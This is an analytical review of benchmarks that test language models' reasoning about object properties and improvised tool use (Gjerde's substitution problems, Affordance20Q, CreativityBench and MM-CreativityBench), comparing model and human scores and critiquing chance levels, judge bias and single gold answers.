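For their own version, Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems and added a second associated object to each. In one, the solver has to keep warm without a jacket, using a bowl, boxer shorts, curtains or an umbrella. The shorts and the umbrella are associated with jackets, but only the curtains are large and soft enough to wrap around a body. In another, a swimming cap has to replace a glass for carrying water, and the tempting wrong choices are a plate and a fork. To infer the answer, a solver has to recognize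 that a glass can carry water because it is watertight and hollow, that the cap is also watertight and can form a hollow, and that the stiffness of the glass doesn't matter.

The first experiment, also reported in *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 100 adults in the UK with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models were tested with a plain prompt to name only the chosen object and a chain-of-thought prompt to evaluate each option separately before choosing.

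| Test-taker | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | about 73% |
| GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | about 46% |
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | about 38% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The paper's overall averages of 74.5% for GPT-4o and 38.7% for GPT-3.5 include the chain-of-thought runs, which the plain-prompt figures in the table exclude.

GPT-3.5's answers show how a model can fail to apply a property it has learned. It chose the swimming cap only 10% of the time, even with chain-of-thought prompting, and one answer rejected the cap because it is meant "to keep water out rather than hold it in". GPT-4o always chose the cap, explaining that it forms a container when turned upside down. For sweeping a floor without a broom, GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, which it described as a hair accessory, whereas GPT-4o compared the wig's strands to bristles.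 Scores of 0% and 10% are well below the 25% expected from guessing, so GPT-3.5 was systematically favoring the wrong objects. Gjerde and colleagues picked these examples because the two models differed on them, so the examples don't show how common each mistake was.

Gjerde's chain-of-thought prompt added about 12 points to GPT-4o's score. The prompt can't have taught the model anything new about objects such as wigs, so GPT-4o must sometimes have failed to use information it already had when given the plain prompt. The list of reasoning steps in the *CreativityBench* study helped GPT-4.1-mini much less on MacGyver problems. One likely reason is that Gjerde's prompt makes the model consider the right object, which is always one of four options, while a MacGyver solver still has to find a use for the object.

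GPT-4o's tie with people is approximate, since each of the 20 problems is worth five points. The comparison may also have slightly favoured people, who answered all 20 problems in a row and could have noticed that the objects that seem to belong are always wrong, whereas the models saw each problem separately. Only 23% of the participants said they had reasoned about properties, while 65% said they had visualised the task and 12% said they had relied on intuition.

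### More options, and pictures instead of names

The second experiment added Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with two new conditions. One gave test-takers more objects to choose from, which lowered accuracy for both people and models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did far better than guessing.

In the other condition, pictures replaced the names of the objects. This made little difference to people or GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy dropped significantly. GPT-4o's result shows that it could recognise the objects, which is a limited form of visual grounding. Once a model has recognised a swimming cap, it can answer as if it had read the name. Testing whether it can see an object's properties would require pictures of unusual examples, such as a cap with a hole in it.

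These experiments make simple association a poor explanation for GPT-4o's success, but they are weaker evidence against recall. Gjerde and colleagues wrote the problems from scratch, so GPT-4o's training data probably didn't include the questions, but it may have included some of the uses. Wearing curtains, for example, is well known from *The Sound of Music*, in which a governess sews play clothes out of them. The problems are now public, so a newer model could have trained on them.

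### Twenty questions about a hidden object

Jiang and colleagues argue that every earlier text benchmark names or describes the object, so a model that reads "knife" can answer "cutting" without considering that a knife has a hard, sharp edge. In Affordance20Q, the model sees eight possible affordances, such as piercing, storing liquid or floating on water, and has to work out which one a hidden object has. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface, but it can't ask what the object is or what people use it for.

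A second language model, Qwen3-14B, uses a description of the object to answer the questions. It also rejects questions that break the rules. Three rejections in a row end the game. The player gets one final guess, which must match the gold answer.

The benchmark has 1,009 games with 454 objects and 59 affordances. The team removed objects such as microwaves, whose function depends on machinery that questions about shape or material would not reveal. People then checked which affordances each object has. When three other people relabelled a sample, their majority agreed with the answer key 85.2% of the time. Each game relies on eight labels, so if the disagreements are spread evenly, a typical game contains about one disputed label. A player could therefore lose by choosing an affordance that the object arguably has.

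| Player | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9% | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4% | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3% | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 14.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.4% | 15.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.8% | 16.9 |
| Nemotron 9B | 14.9% | 8.6 |
| Program that picks the most informative question | 51.2% | 4.6 |
| Program that always asks the same 20 questions | 24.8% | 20.0 |
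| Guessing | 12.5% | |

The human score comes from five university students who played 30% of the games. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are 2025 models, and their successors may well do better. Jiang and colleagues also capped each of the player's replies at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have left the two models little room for their usual long reasoning.

Some losses had nothing to do with affordances. GPT-5 mini had 36.4% of its games cut short for asking improper questions, and without those games its success rate would be 35.8%. The model answering the questions also gave wrong answers about 7% of the time, or roughly once in a game of 15 questions. That seems to matter less, since success rates changed by at most 2.6 points when GPT-5 answered instead.

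### Running out of good questions

Jiang and colleagues traced most of the trouble to the questions themselves. To measure how useful a question was, they chose ten typical objects for each affordance and, after every answer, counted how many still fitted everything the player had learned. An affordance's share of the remaining objects serves as its probability, *b*. The information gain at turn *t* is the sum, over the eight affordances, of

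*b*ₜ × log₂(*b*ₜ / *b*ₜ₋₁)

Each affordance starts with a probability of 1/8. If the first answer rules out all the objects for four affordances and none for the other four, the other four rise to 1/4 each, and the gain is 4 × 1/4 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Three answers that each halved the possibilities would leave a single affordance.

The models started with reasonable questions, usually about material and then shape. After the fifth turn, information gain fell sharply and then approached zero. Some decline is unavoidable because there is less left to learn, but the models lost most of their games, so they had not learned enough. A few also failed to use what they had learned. In one game, MiniMax-M2.5 had enough evidence by its fifth question to conclude that the object, a knife, could pierce things, but it still guessed wrong.

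Success also varied between affordances. The models did best on those that follow from one property, such as conducting heat, which they got right 55.2% of the time once they could establish that an object was metal. They won only 10.6% of games where the answer was hanging from above, which an object can do if it has a hook, a ring or a strap. Sinking in water was the hardest, at 3.8%. Whether an object sinks depends on its material and any hollow space inside, and players can't ask about weight directly under the rules. Difficulty alone can't explain a score below the 12.5% expected from guessing, so the models must have tended to avoid this answer. They may have preferred the alternatives because sinking is something an object does by itself and is hardly a use.

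Models also ask fewer useful questions late in games that don't involve affordances. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found that in ordinary Twenty Questions, models narrow things down most with their first broad questions, and many make less progress when they need finer distinctions. In *GuessingGame* (2025), where models identify hidden objects through open-ended questions, games were much shorter when the questions were more informative. So Affordance20Q partly measures general search skill. The program that picks the most informative question is further evidence of this, since it beat every model using a table of typical objects, with no information about why a sharp edge pierces.

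People also struggled to keep asking good questions. Around the tenth turn, they tended to pick from the two or three remaining affordances, and some said they couldn't think of a question to tell these apart. They still won more games than any model, and only Nemotron 9B, which won the fewest, took fewer turns on average.

Jiang and colleagues tried to supply the missing knowledge by giving the models written rules linking properties to affordances. For example, one rule for piercing requires part of the object to be pointed, rigid and thin. The rules raised the scores of all eight smaller open models, by 4 to 15 points, but lowered those of most of the stronger models. They covered the right answer in only about two thirds of the games, and models given the rules were much more likely to choose affordances that had a rule. Success rose by an average of 17.7 points where the right answer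 had a rule and fell by 25 points where it didn't. This bias explains some of the gain, so the experiment only roughly measures how much the models lacked knowledge of affordances.

### What hiding the name rules out

To check that names make the task easier, Jiang and colleagues turned 295 games into multiple-choice questions that named the object. The models scored between 54.6% and 75.6%, far above their results on the same games with the name hidden. The paper treats this as evidence of a recall shortcut. But a model that reasoned entirely from properties would also improve, because it could get all of the object's properties from the name instead of having to search for them. Giving models the full list of properties without the name would separate the two explanations, but none of the paper's three validity checks does this.

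Another check tested whether models win by silently identifying the object and then recalling its uses. Four models reread the questions and answers from games they had won and tried to name the object. They succeeded between 3.5% and 9.2% of the time, so models probably don't usually win this way. The result doesn't rule out a looser kind of recall, such as deciding that the object is some sort of blade and remembering what blades do.

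For the last check, the team altered the objects in 30 games, for instance by making a bladed tool soft and flexible, so that a different affordance became correct and the original answer became a distractor. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 50% of the altered games, compared with 43.3% of the originals, and never chose the old answer. GPT-5 fell from 43.3% to 30%, a difference of four games, and chose the old answer twice. The models clearly used what they were told about the object. The old answer may have been a weak distractor, though, because the models rarely identified the object as a blade. Telling them "this is a knife with a soft rubber blade" would be a tougher test of whether they can disregard what they recall about knives.

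### Whether the two results agree

GPT-4o's success and the newer models' failure are compatible because the two tests give models different information. Gjerde's problems name every object, so a model only has to apply what it knows about swimming caps, for example. In Affordance20Q, it must first find out what the object is like. When Jiang and colleagues named the objects, the best model got about three quarters of the questions right, with eight options for each. There is no human score for that version, so it's unclear whether the gap between models and people would remain.

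Together, the results suggest that models from 2024 onwards can often connect properties to uses but are poor at deciding which properties to ask about. The evidence that they can connect properties to uses is better for GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting than for the models in Affordance20Q, most of which barely beat a fixed list of questions or did worse. Affordance20Q also has little to do with creativity, since the right answer can be an ordinary use, such as piercing for a knife. A model could score very well on it without ever thinking of an unusual use, such as sweeping a floor with a wig.

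## CreativityBench: finding the right part of the right object

Unlike Affordance20Q, which hides the object from the model, *CreativityBench* describes its objects in detail. A team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Amazon and Columbia University released the benchmark in May 2026. Each task gives a household problem and a scene with several objects, and lists the shape, material and condition of every part of every object. The model has to name one part of one object that would solve the problem and explain how to use it. Ten models chose the intended object 51.5% of the time on average, but got both the object and the part right only 19.1% of the time. People scored even lower, which raises the question of whether the intended answer was usually the only good one.

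### A database of parts and their uses

The tasks come from a database that GPT-5.2 wrote under human supervision. It covers eight household scenes, including a kitchen, a garage and a garden. GPT-5.2 divided each object into at most eight non-overlapping parts, listed each part's attributes, and then listed the affordances that follow from those attributes.

| Contents | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|
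| Objects ("entities") | 3,816 | 477 per scene |
| Parts | 26,238 | 6.9 per object |
| Physical attributes | 288,318 | 11.0 per part |
| State attributes | 124,972 | 4.8 per part |
| Affordances | 157,427 | 6.0 per part |

The range of objects is narrower than the first row suggests. GPT-5.2 started with 50 objects per scene, or 400 in all, and the other entities are variants of these in different materials or conditions. Some variants have different uses, though. For example, an empty vacuum bag can store things, while a full one can serve as a cushion.

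Each affordance comes with up to three conditions. The use condition is what someone has to do to the part first, the environment condition is what the surroundings must provide, and the recipient condition describes the object the part acts on. In one example from the team's instructions to GPT-5.2, the lens from a pair of reading glasses can be used to cut things. The use condition is to break the lens, and there is no environment condition. The recipient must be fairly thin and no harder than glass, such as tape or paper. The entry also lists ways to fail, such as ending up with pieces too small to grip.

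GPT-5.2 had to write exactly six affordances for every part. One is the part's intended use (level 0). The other five are "emergency" uses, one for each level from 1 (people would rarely do this) to 5 (easy and natural). Using the broken lens is at level 2 because it's dangerous and ruins the glasses. Requiring one use per level makes the levels hard to compare across parts. GPT-5.2 had to give a screw a level 5 use even if it has no good second use, and a length of rope a level 1 use even if it has a dozen good ones.

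Human reviewers checked a sample of 0.1% of the database and accepted about 95% of that sample. That is a good rate for automatic annotation, but each task describes dozens of parts, so if one part in twenty had a faulty description, most tasks would contain at least one.

### Building a task backwards

For each task, the team chose an affordance from the database as the answer and had GPT-5.2 invent a problem that the affordance would solve. One example in the instructions starts from the affordance of applying a little moisture to a surface, apparently with a sponge tip.

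The team used a program to group the affordances in each scene by the similarity of their descriptions, which produced 3,200 to 3,700 clusters per scene. To get a mix of common and rare uses, the team then sampled from small, medium and large clusters and from all six levels. The tasks are roughly balanced across levels, so about a sixth are at level 0, which calls for a part's ordinary use. Those tasks test whether a model can find a suitable tool, but not whether it can use one creatively.

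GPT-5.2 next wrote the problem from the point of view of someone who has it. In the example, the owner of a fabric jacket with a small lunch stain wants to treat only the stain before washing the jacket, but has no spray bottle or wet cloth. The instructions warn against asking how to make a damp spot on an absorbent surface, since that describes the solution, and against mentioning the sponge tip.

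GPT-5.2 then checked for uniqueness by comparing the sponge tip with every other part of the same object. If another part would do the job better, or if the choice was too close, the team discarded the affordance and sampled a new one. If the sponge tip passed, GPT-5.2 judged whether each part of 30 other objects from the database could play a similar role. If a part could, GPT-5.2 compared it with the sponge tip on ease of access, side effects, safety, how common the use is and how willing people would be to try it, and rated the difficulty of the decision from 1 to 5. The team excluded any object with a part that beat the sponge tip or came too close to it.

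The remaining objects served as distractors, with 3, 6, 9 or 12 in each scene. In some scenes all the distractors could do a similar job less well, in others none could, and in the rest half could. Finally, GPT-5.2 described the scene and wrote out a solution for the LLM judge to consult.

This process produced 14,280 tasks but far fewer separate problems. The published settings specify ten affordances for each combination of scene, level and cluster size, which makes at most 8 × 6 × 3 × 10 = 1,440 problems. Each apparently appears in about ten tasks on average, with different distractors. As with PROST's stacking questions, a model that misunderstands one problem can therefore lose many points.

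The uniqueness check might also miss a part that solves the problem in a different way, because GPT-5.2 is instructed to look for parts that could serve the same purpose as the gold affordance. If the stain on the jacket is grease, for example, talcum powder could soak it up without any moisture. GPT-5.2 might decide that powder can't do what a sponge tip does and leave it in the scene as a distractor. A model that chose the powder would then get no credit.

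### Scores and the chance level

A program scores each answer by comparing the names of the chosen object and part with the gold answer. The entity correct rate is the share of tasks where the object matches, and the gold correct rate is the share where both match. The last column below divides the gold correct rate by the entity correct rate, which gives how often a model that chose the intended object also chose the intended part.

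| Model | Entity correct rate | Gold correct rate | Intended part, given the intended object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 24.8% | 40% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 21.5% | 39% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.6% | 20.9% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 18.8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% | 35% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.6% | 16.9% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% | 47% |
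| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9% | 15.3% | 41% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2% | 11.9% | 21% |
| Average | 51.5% | 19.1% | 37% |

These percentages look low partly because each task has many possible answers. With 3, 6, 9 or 12 distractors, a scene has 4, 7, 10 or 13 objects. If the four sizes are equally common, a random guess finds the intended object in (1/4 + 1/7 + 1/10 + 1/13) ÷ 4 = 14.2% of tasks. Objects have 6.9 parts on average, so a random guess at the part is right about 14.5% of the time. Guessing both at random gives a gold correct rate of about 2%, and the average model's rate was roughly nine times that.

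The drop from 51.5% for choosing the right object to 19.1% for choosing both the right object and the right part overstates how much harder the part is to choose, because the second score requires two correct choices. A model that found the right object 51.5% of the time and then guessed the part would score only 7.5%. CreativityBench treats the drop as evidence that models often recognise a useful object without knowing which part of it does the job. It's fairer to compare the 51.5% for objects with the 37% for parts when the object was right, since guessing gives about 14% for each. Choosing the part still looks harder, but by a much smaller margin. GPT-5 Nano is the clearest example of a model that finds objects but not parts. It had the third-highest score for choosing the right object, but its choice of part was only slightly better than a guess.

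Within each family, larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. Qwen3's gold correct rate rose by six points from 4 to 14 billion parameters, and by only one more point from 14 to 32 billion. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

When a model chose the intended object and part, an LLM judge (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) rated its explanation from 1 to 5. Feasibility averaged 3.59 and physical grounding 3.20. Models most often neglected the recipient condition, which averaged 2.80. GPT-5.2's explanations scored 4.39 for feasibility and 3.87 for grounding. Qwen3-32B found the intended part more often, but its explanations scored only 3.23 and 2.97. The team concludes that discovering unusual uses and reasoning carefully about them are separate abilities. Another possibility is that GPT-5.2 more often found a good answer that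 wasn't the intended one.

### Rare uses and distractors

Models did worst when the gold affordance came from a small cluster, where few other parts in the scene's database have a similar use. They also did worse on emergency uses at levels 1 and 2 than on those at levels 3 to 5. The team takes this as a sign that models struggle with rare uses. That seems plausible, but by definition people would turn to a level 1 use only if they had nothing else, so it makes a good gold answer only if the uniqueness check removed every better option.

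Adding distractors lowered every model's score. A small part of the drop comes from fewer lucky guesses, because the chance of guessing both the object and the part correctly falls from about 3.6% with three distractors to 1.1% with twelve.

Surprisingly, models did better when the distractors could do a similar job to the gold part than when they couldn't. CreativityBench suggests that similar objects act as a hint. If several things in the scene can hold moisture, a model may infer that the jacket needs moisture.

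The way the team built the tasks could produce the same pattern. A scene can be filled with similar distractors only if the use is fairly common, and common uses are easier anyway. The balanced sampling should limit this effect but may not remove it. The gap in the uniqueness check could also contribute, because an object that solves the problem in a different way, like the talcum powder, would count as dissimilar. Scenes full of dissimilar objects might therefore contain more good answers that the scoring rejects.

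### Reasoning prompts and inspecting objects one by one

The team tried three changes to how models take the test, mostly on a sample of about 1,400 tasks. Under standard conditions, GPT-5.2 scored 14.2% on this sample and 18.2% on the full set. That difference is larger than chance would normally produce, so it's safest to compare results within the sample.

One change was to raise the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. This slightly helped GPT-5.2 but generally hurt smaller models, which began to name objects and parts that weren't in the scene.

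The other two changes were to prescribe a series of reasoning steps and to make the test interactive. In the interactive version, the model has to request each object's description separately and can answer at any time. The table gives gold correct rates for six of the eight models the team tested this way.

| Model | Standard | Prescribed steps | Interactive | Average turns when interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
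| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% | 14.0% | 8.3% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 12.0% | 11.1% | 3.9% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.9% | 25.9% | 7.0% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.4% | 23.9% | 8.8% | 2.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.5% | 23.0% | 4.7% | 7.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 19.3% | 23.2% | 6.4% | 5.4 |

The prescribed steps made little difference except for Llama and Ministral, which gained almost four points each. The standard prompt already tells the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, so the comparison shows only that the prescribed steps were rarely much better than the model's own, not whether chain-of-thought prompting helps. This is consistent with the small effect that a similar list had on GPT-4.1-mini's MacGyver solutions.

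Every model did much worse in the interactive version. The team blames poor exploration, since most models looked at only a few objects before answering. When GPT-5.2 chose the wrong object, it had looked at the intended one only 8.3% of the time.

Looking at more objects didn't solve the problem. GPT-5 Nano and Llama-3-70B took the most turns and got the lowest scores. In 68.0% of the tasks where Llama chose a different object from the intended one, it had already seen the intended object's description. By contrast, GPT-5.2 never requested the intended object's description in about 70% of the tasks it got completely right. It must have relied on what such objects are usually like, so those successes are weak evidence that it can reason from the listed attributes.

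### The human study

Ten people with a background in science or engineering tried 100 of the tasks. They chose the intended object 45.0% of the time and both the object and the part 14.6% of the time, both below the averages for the ten models. With only 100 tasks, the gap between people and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance, but Qwen3-32B's 11-point lead over people probably isn't. The comparison isn't exact, because the models' scores come from the full set of tasks.

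After answering, the participants saw the gold answer and the reasons recorded in the database for preferring it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the gold answers an average of 3.58 for persuasiveness, 3.80 for feasibility and 3.92 for creativity. The team concludes that the gold answers are generally valid and that people scored poorly because the task is mentally exhausting.

CreativityBench requires a lot of reading. A scene with 13 objects has about 90 parts with nearly 16 attributes each, or around 1,400 attributes in total. Someone in a real kitchen can see at a glance that a spatula is thin and flat, but in this test they would have to find that in a long list and remember it while reading about the other objects. CreativityBench acknowledges that this is closer to inspecting symbols than to everyday improvising.

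But if reading so many descriptions were the main problem, people should do much better with 4 objects than with 13. CreativityBench reports that the number of distractors affected people less than it affected models, and suggests that even the smaller scenes were a burden. The weaker effect on people doesn't favour the paper's explanation, but about 25 tasks for each scene size are too few to rule it out.

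Alternatively, many tasks may have several good answers, and people chose a different one. The persuasiveness ratings can't exclude this, because a person can find the gold answer convincing and still think their own was just as good. The participants also gave their ratings after reading an argument for the gold answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), people rated the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions on a five-point scale, sometimes after reading an argument written by GPT-4o. Arguments against correct answers lowered those answers' average rating by 1.1 to 1.4 points, and arguments for wrong answers raised theirs by almost half a point. Arguments for correct answers lowered the rating slightly, perhaps because they made something obvious sound doubtful. So we can't say how much the reasons in the *CreativityBench* study helped the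 gold answers, but they could easily have made people less confident in their own.

By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that people beat every model tested on Affordance20Q. The two tests differ too much to support a firm conclusion, but this result suggests that people aren't generally worse than models at connecting an object's properties to its uses.

### One gold answer for each task

CreativityBench doesn't claim that each problem has only one solution. It defends using a single gold answer as a way to get clear measurements, and its uniqueness check removes tasks with a better or equally good alternative. However, the scoring treats a slightly worse solution the same as an absurd one.

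Even ordinary multiple-choice questions can have this problem. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) had people rate each answer option separately for 250 questions from two benchmarks. In 22.4% of the questions, the option with the highest average rating wasn't the gold answer. When people saw all the options together, however, the majority choice matched the gold answer more than 87% of the time. Those questions had only three or five options, whereas an average *CreativityBench* scene has nearly 60 parts to choose from, and people rarely agreed with the benchmark's gold answers.

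GPT-5.2's own score is also hard to explain if the gold answers are clearly the best. While the tasks were being built, GPT-5.2 compared the gold part with every other part in the scene and kept the gold part each time. The same preferences would have given it a nearly perfect score on the test. Instead, it chose a different object in 47.9% of tasks and a different part of the intended object in another 33.9%. Comparing two parts is easier than choosing among 60, which may explain some of the gap. But GPT-5.2 may also have been too reluctant to switch in the comparisons, because it started with the gold part and was asked whether to replace it.

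The judge rated each proposed action from 1 to 5 on how realistically someone could carry it out. These feasibility ratings are a more direct way to check whether the rejected answers were bad.

| Model | Intended object and part | Intended object, different part | Different object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.39 | 3.72 | 4.30 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.26 | 3.92 | 4.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.67 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
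| Qwen3-32B | 3.23 | 2.79 | 2.69 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.48 | 2.37 | 2.16 |
| Average of ten models | 3.59 | 2.99 | 3.08 |

When GPT-5.2 chose a different object, the judge rated its plans almost as feasible as when it chose the intended one. GPT-5 Mini's plans scored higher with a different object. The ratings for Llama and Qwen3-32B fell much further, so many of their rejected answers probably were bad. If so, the scoring most penalizes the models that are best at finding alternatives, and Qwen3-32B's lead over GPT-5.2 may not mean it is better at creative tool use. This evidence is only suggestive, because the ratings come from a single LLM judge and each column covers different tasks.

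The team's main evidence against the alternatives is that when the same judge compared each rejected answer with the gold one, it chose the gold answer more than 95% of the time. Before deciding, however, the judge read the argument GPT-5.2 had written during the uniqueness check for keeping the gold answer over that part. It had such an argument nearly every time, because the team had already removed every object for which GPT-5.2 preferred the alternative or found the choice too close. The lowest score on the judge's scale was for predictions that were "somewhat reasonable" but clearly worse after reading that argument.

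Language models tend to accept material like this. In the experiment by Palta and colleagues, arguments changed the ratings given by 17 language models as well as those given by people. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.2, marked answers to physics questions. When given a false solution, the models marked less accurately because they deferred to it, although they still ranked the answers in much the same order. A win rate of 95% under these conditions mostly shows that the judge accepted GPT-5.2's earlier decisions.

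The same problem affects the team's analysis of why answers failed. For a tenth of each model's failures, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read the reason for preferring the gold answer and assigned it to one of four categories:

- physical invalidity, such as relying on a feature the object doesn't have or a material that can't do the job;
- practical infeasibility, such as having to destroy the object or get at a part that is hard to reach;
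- risk or a broken constraint, such as a plan that is unsafe or unhygienic;
- comparative inferiority, where the answer would work but the gold answer is better or more usual.

Physical invalidity was the most common category for every model, and comparative inferiority was a relatively rare contributing cause. The most frequent specific fault was choosing an object with the wrong shape, material or mechanics. GPT-5 Mini agreed with Gemini's choice of main category in 90.9% of cases, and Qwen3-32B in 83.3%. But all three models classified the same reasons and were instructed to rely on those reasons alone, so they could agree without checking whether the answer would work.

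For GPT-5.2, this analysis also conflicts with the feasibility ratings, although both come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The judge rated the plans that used a different object 4.30 for feasibility and 4.39 for physical grounding. But when given only the reasons for rejecting GPT-5.2's answers, it classified most of the problems as physical. People would have to check a sample of these answers to determine which result is more accurate.

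The existence of several good answers can't fully explain the low scores. Qwen3-4B's plans with a different object scored only 1.87 for feasibility, so most of them probably wouldn't have worked. Scenes with similar distractors were also easier, whereas we would expect them to be the hardest if alternatives were the main reason for low scores, since those objects can do the job according to GPT-5.2.

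Matching against a gold answer usually makes a benchmark too strict rather than too lenient. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a grader compared 624 answers to open-ended factual questions with lists of reference answers. It wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5, mostly because the lists were incomplete. In *CreativityBench*, a mismatch is likewise much weaker evidence that a model failed than a match is that it found something useful. A match is fairly good evidence, although the model could have guessed or misunderstood how to use the part.

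Researchers could find out how many good answers the benchmark rejects by showing people the rejected and gold answers side by side, unlabeled and without the supporting arguments. Qian and colleagues acknowledge in their follow-up benchmark with pictures that a problem may have several solutions, but each task there still has a single gold object and part.

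## MM-CreativityBench: finding the usable part in a picture

MM-CreativityBench replaces most of the long attribute lists in *CreativityBench* with pictures. Qian and colleagues built its 333 test tasks from the same affordance database. A model sees a scene, chooses which objects and parts to look at more closely, and then names the part it would use to solve a household problem. The best of the eight models in their main comparison chose both the intended object and the intended part in 24.0% of tasks. After training on similar tasks, a much smaller model reached 41.7%, but it's unclear how much of that gain reflects better physical judgement.

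### From database entry to picture

As in *CreativityBench*, each task was built from its answer. A part and a use for it were chosen first, and GPT-5.4 then wrote a problem that they would solve. The team also added distractor objects, some with parts that look suitable but lack a crucial property, and others that just belong in the same room. Human annotators then checked every task and reworded or dropped it where necessary, whereas in *CreativityBench* GPT-5.2 did the equivalent check.

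A Gemini image generator then drew each object on a white background, with the names of its parts written beside them. It used that picture as a reference to draw a close-up of each part. Finally, it put all the objects together in an unlabelled scene, with little else that could serve as an unintended solution. The test set has 974 objects and 6,344 parts, or about 6.5 parts per object.

Some important properties don't show up in a picture. GPT-5.4 judged whether the pictures showed each attribute clearly enough, and the team added a written note where they didn't. Distractors have these notes too, so a note doesn't give away the answer. But a model can often read what a part is made of instead of recognising the material in the picture.

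At the start of a task, the model gets the problem, the scene and the names of the objects. On each turn it can do one of three things:

- inspect an object, which returns its picture and a list of its parts;
- inspect a part, which returns the close-up and the notes on its material and condition;
- answer with an object, a part and an explanation of how to use it.

In the main setting, the model keeps the scene and only the most recent close-up in view. The instructions encourage it to compare several candidates before answering.

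### The hook and the shower rod

In one published case, a metal towel hook presses into a painted bathroom wall, and someone wants to protect the paint. The objects include a microfibre hand towel, a razor and a shower curtain rod that stays up by pushing against the walls. The gold answer is the rod's rubber end pads.

Qwen3-VL-8B, an open multimodal model, inspected the towel and then its surface, which the notes described as very plush, slightly wet and slightly hot. It answered on its third turn that a piece of the towel would cushion the hook. It had ruled out the rod as rigid without inspecting it, so it never found the pads.

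After training, the same model also looked at the towel but kept searching. On its eighth turn, it inspected the rod and got a list of six parts, including the pads. On the ninth, it looked at the pads, which the notes described as soft, stretchable, slightly tacky rubber. On the tenth, it chose them, explaining that rubber would absorb the pressure and stay in place.

This is a good example of part-level reasoning because only the rod's pads are useful for this job. Qian and colleagues argue that a towel could bunch up or slip, while a pad would stay at the pressure point and spread the force. But the rod needs its pads to grip the walls, so taking one off might bring down the shower curtain. Many people would fold a cloth behind the hook instead, which earns no credit. The notes also listed the pad's softness and grip, the properties that determined the answer, so the model barely needed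 the close-up.

### Results and how much the models looked

| Model | Gold correct rate | Entity correct rate | Turns | Objects inspected | Parts inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.0% | 44.7% | 8.8 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.2% | 43.5% | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.2% | 44.1% | 13.5 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 18.3% | 40.8% | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18.3% | 40.2% | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
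| Gemma 4 31B | 16.5% | 35.4% | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 15.6% | 42.6% | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 15.0% | 34.5% | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Scenes seem to contain about seven objects, since a trained model that inspected nearly all of them looked at an average of 6.6 per scene. Guessing both the object and the part at random would then succeed in about 1/7 × 1/6.5 = 2% of tasks.

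Qian and colleagues conclude that models can often find the right object but have trouble judging its parts. Answering too early seems to explain GPT-5.4's errors better. It chose the intended object in 145 tasks but had inspected that object in only 74 of them. In the other 71, it had never seen the list of parts, so it could match the gold part only by guessing its name. If none of those guesses were correct, all 64 of its fully correct answers came from the 74 tasks where it had seen the list, and it chose the right part in 86% of them.

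Whenever Qwen3-VL-32B chose the intended object, it had already inspected it, but it picked the right part in only 80 of those 149 cases (54%). When it chose the wrong object, it had already inspected the intended one 75% of the time, compared with 22% for GPT-5.4.

Looking at more things didn't reliably help. Qwen3-VL-8B took more than three times as many turns as GPT-5.4 and got the same gold correct rate. It wasted some of its turns going back to a part it had already seen, which happened in 30% of tasks.

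### Which differences could be chance

With only 333 tasks, a model's score depends noticeably on which tasks happened to be in the test. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of GPT-5.4's gold correct rate is √(0.192 × 0.808 / 333) = 2.2 percentage points, so its 95% margin of error is about 4.2 points either way. The margin for Qwen3-VL-32B is 4.6 points. The margin for the difference between the two models is larger, √(4.2² + 4.6²) = 6.2 points, because both scores are uncertain.

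Qwen3-VL-32B's lead over GPT-5.4 is 4.8 points, which could easily be chance. The only differences in gold correct rate between models in the table that exceed the margin are Qwen3-VL-32B's leads over Gemma 4 31B (7.5 points) and the two InternVL models (8.4 and 9.0). Even these three are a little doubtful, because eight models make 28 pairs, and one or two pairs would exceed the margin by chance if all the models were equally good. A task-by-task comparison could detect smaller differences, since every model answered the same tasks.

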